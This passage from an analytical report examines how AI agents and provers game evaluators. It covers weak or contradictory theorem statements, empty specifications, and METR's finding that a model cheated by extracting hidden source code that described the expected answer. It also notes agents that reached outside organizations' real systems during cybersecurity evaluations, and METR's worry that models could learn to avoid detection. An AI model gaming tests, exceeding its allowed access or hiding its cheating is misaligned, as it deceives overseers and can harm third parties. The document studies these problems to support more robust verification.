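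Such a mistake can be small. In another example, a benchmark problem concerned an endless string of letters that repeats every N letters and no sooner. The formal version said that the string does not repeat with any period smaller than N, but it did not exclude zero, and every string trivially repeats with period zero. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them in a few steps. The benchmark's developers have since corrected the problem.

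Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such flaws in 13 versions of five popular benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total. Their software raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, it produced a machine-checked demonstration of a flaw, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Exactly half of these were in one benchmark, ProverBench, and involved axioms or placeholders that a prover could cite in place of a proof. Some problems appear in several versions, so these figures aren't error rates.

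They also count flaws rather than gaming, and many of the flaws don't help a prover. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried two provers on 20 problems with demonstrated flaws. Neither solved any, because the statements were impossible to prove. After a person corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. An attacker may benefit from any mistake in a specification, but a prover benefits only from mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. Such mistakes do raise scores. The provers the team tested solved fewer problems on a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark, which repairs statements that were too weak.

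An AI system has even more freedom when it writes the specification as well as the proof, because it can choose a condition that is true of every program, such as that the output equals itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists weak or empty specifications as a way to game a verifier. *ExVerus* (2026), which is about repairing proofs for Rust programs, found such conditions in many of the tasks in a machine-translated collection. To remove them, the team had a language model judge each task five times and followed the majority, which left 67 tasks. Some empty specifications may remain, because the model could have misjudged them.

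None of these works reports a prover that gained credit through a numerical tolerance, although rounding errors have let attackers past verified image classifiers.

The documented cases therefore involve weak theorems and the software around the kernel. Developers who accept an agent's proof about the unpacker should run it through a strict checker and read the theorem themselves. Reading the theorem is much less work than reading the proof, but no tool can do it for them completely. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to find mismatches between problems and their formal versions, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of them, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real.

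### Whether gaming grows with capability

More capable systems may game their evaluators more, because they can search faster, understand more of the evaluator and carry out more complicated shortcuts. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this in small simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward but less of the intended one, and sometimes the decline was sudden. Dharna and colleagues argue that large modern models haven't removed the problem and can make it worse.

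But a more capable agent may also find better honest solutions, and an agent takes a shortcut only if it beats the best honest solution it has found. If skipping a check makes a program 10% faster and an honest redesign makes it twice as fast, an agent that can find the redesign may not need the shortcut, though it could still combine the two. Where the shortcut avoids the work altogether, better engineering is unlikely to match it. The best honest store that Liu and colleagues report was 4.6 times as fast as the best existing program on the same workload, while keeping only one bit per key instead of storing the data gave a 37-fold gain.

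Gaming a test can hide a model's capability as well as result from it, as a recent measurement shows. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

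The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

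METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. The longest tasks have the most influence on high estimates, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR records a failure if Sol cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, so frequent cheating lowers its measured ability. The comparison therefore can't show by itself that Sol cheats more than its ability would explain. Counting cheating as success instead would credit Sol with tasks it may have been unable to do.

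METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The results also come from one model, so they don't establish a trend. If future models showed much less cheating, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

A proper test would give models of different ability the same tasks, with known omissions in the requirements, and count how often each model exploits those omissions. Krentsel and colleagues propose benchmarks of roughly this kind, with hidden omissions, changes in the environment and faults in the evaluator. They expect better agents to resolve the common omissions, which would leave rare ones that depend on what a particular organization wants. For example, an agent might know how to delete files properly but not whether they should stay deleted after somebody restores a backup.

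To test proofs, such a benchmark would need a version in which the agent must prove that its program meets a specification. METR's example of the extracted source code relied on a hidden answer. An agent that has to prove a theorem has no hidden answer to extract, but it can still exploit a theorem that is too weak. Comparing versions with and without the proof requirement would show how much gaming the proof prevents and how much it redirects to weaknesses in the specification.

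### What each searcher gains from a gap

The unpacker shows where an optimizer and an adversary part ways. Suppose that one agent writes versions of the program and keeps the fastest that passes its checks, while an attacker sends files to whichever version people end up using:

| Gap | Agent that wants speed | Attacker who sends files |
|---|---|---|
| The specification sets no limit on output size | Exploits it if checking the size takes time | Exploits it to fill the disk |
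| All the test files are alike | Exploits it by tuning the program to them | Gains only if the program then mishandles other files |
| The proof checker has a bug | Exploits it if the fastest version has no valid proof | Gains only if that version is unsafe |
| The runtime miscalculates very large sizes, as lean-zip's did | Ignores it, because it doesn't affect speed | Exploits it to overwrite memory |
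| Power consumption reveals secrets | Ignores it | Exploits it if close enough to measure |

Developers know what score they are asking the agent to raise, so they can go through a proof's assumptions and ask whether breaking each one would raise it. An agent rewarded for speed is likely to cut anything that takes time, so checks, copies and locks are the first things to specify. Developers can also remove the reward for breaking an assumption, for example by stopping the benchmark's clock during safety checks so that the agent gains nothing by dropping them. This wouldn't deter an attacker, because the harm is the attacker's goal or a means to it.

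The more an optimizer can do, the more gaps are useful to it. An agent that can only edit a program has few ways to raise its score, but one that can also run commands and use a network may find that breaking into a system helps. In 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity evaluations gained access to outside organizations' real systems. Krentsel and colleagues cite Anthropic's count of three such cases in the 141,006 runs it reviewed. An optimizer with broad goals and broad access could therefore exploit many of the same gaps as an attacker, though it would have no reason to use a gap that doesn't help its score.

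The two kinds of search can also compound each other, because the optimizer chooses the program and the attacker chooses its input. In the earlier example, only one in a thousand versions of the unpacker lacked a safeguard, but an agent that wrote 10,000 versions almost always chose one of those if the omission made it the fastest. An attacker who can break any version without the safeguard would then almost always succeed with no extra searching, even though the agent selected only for speed. If someone had thought to require a proof that the safeguard was present, it would have prevented both the agent's choice and the attack.
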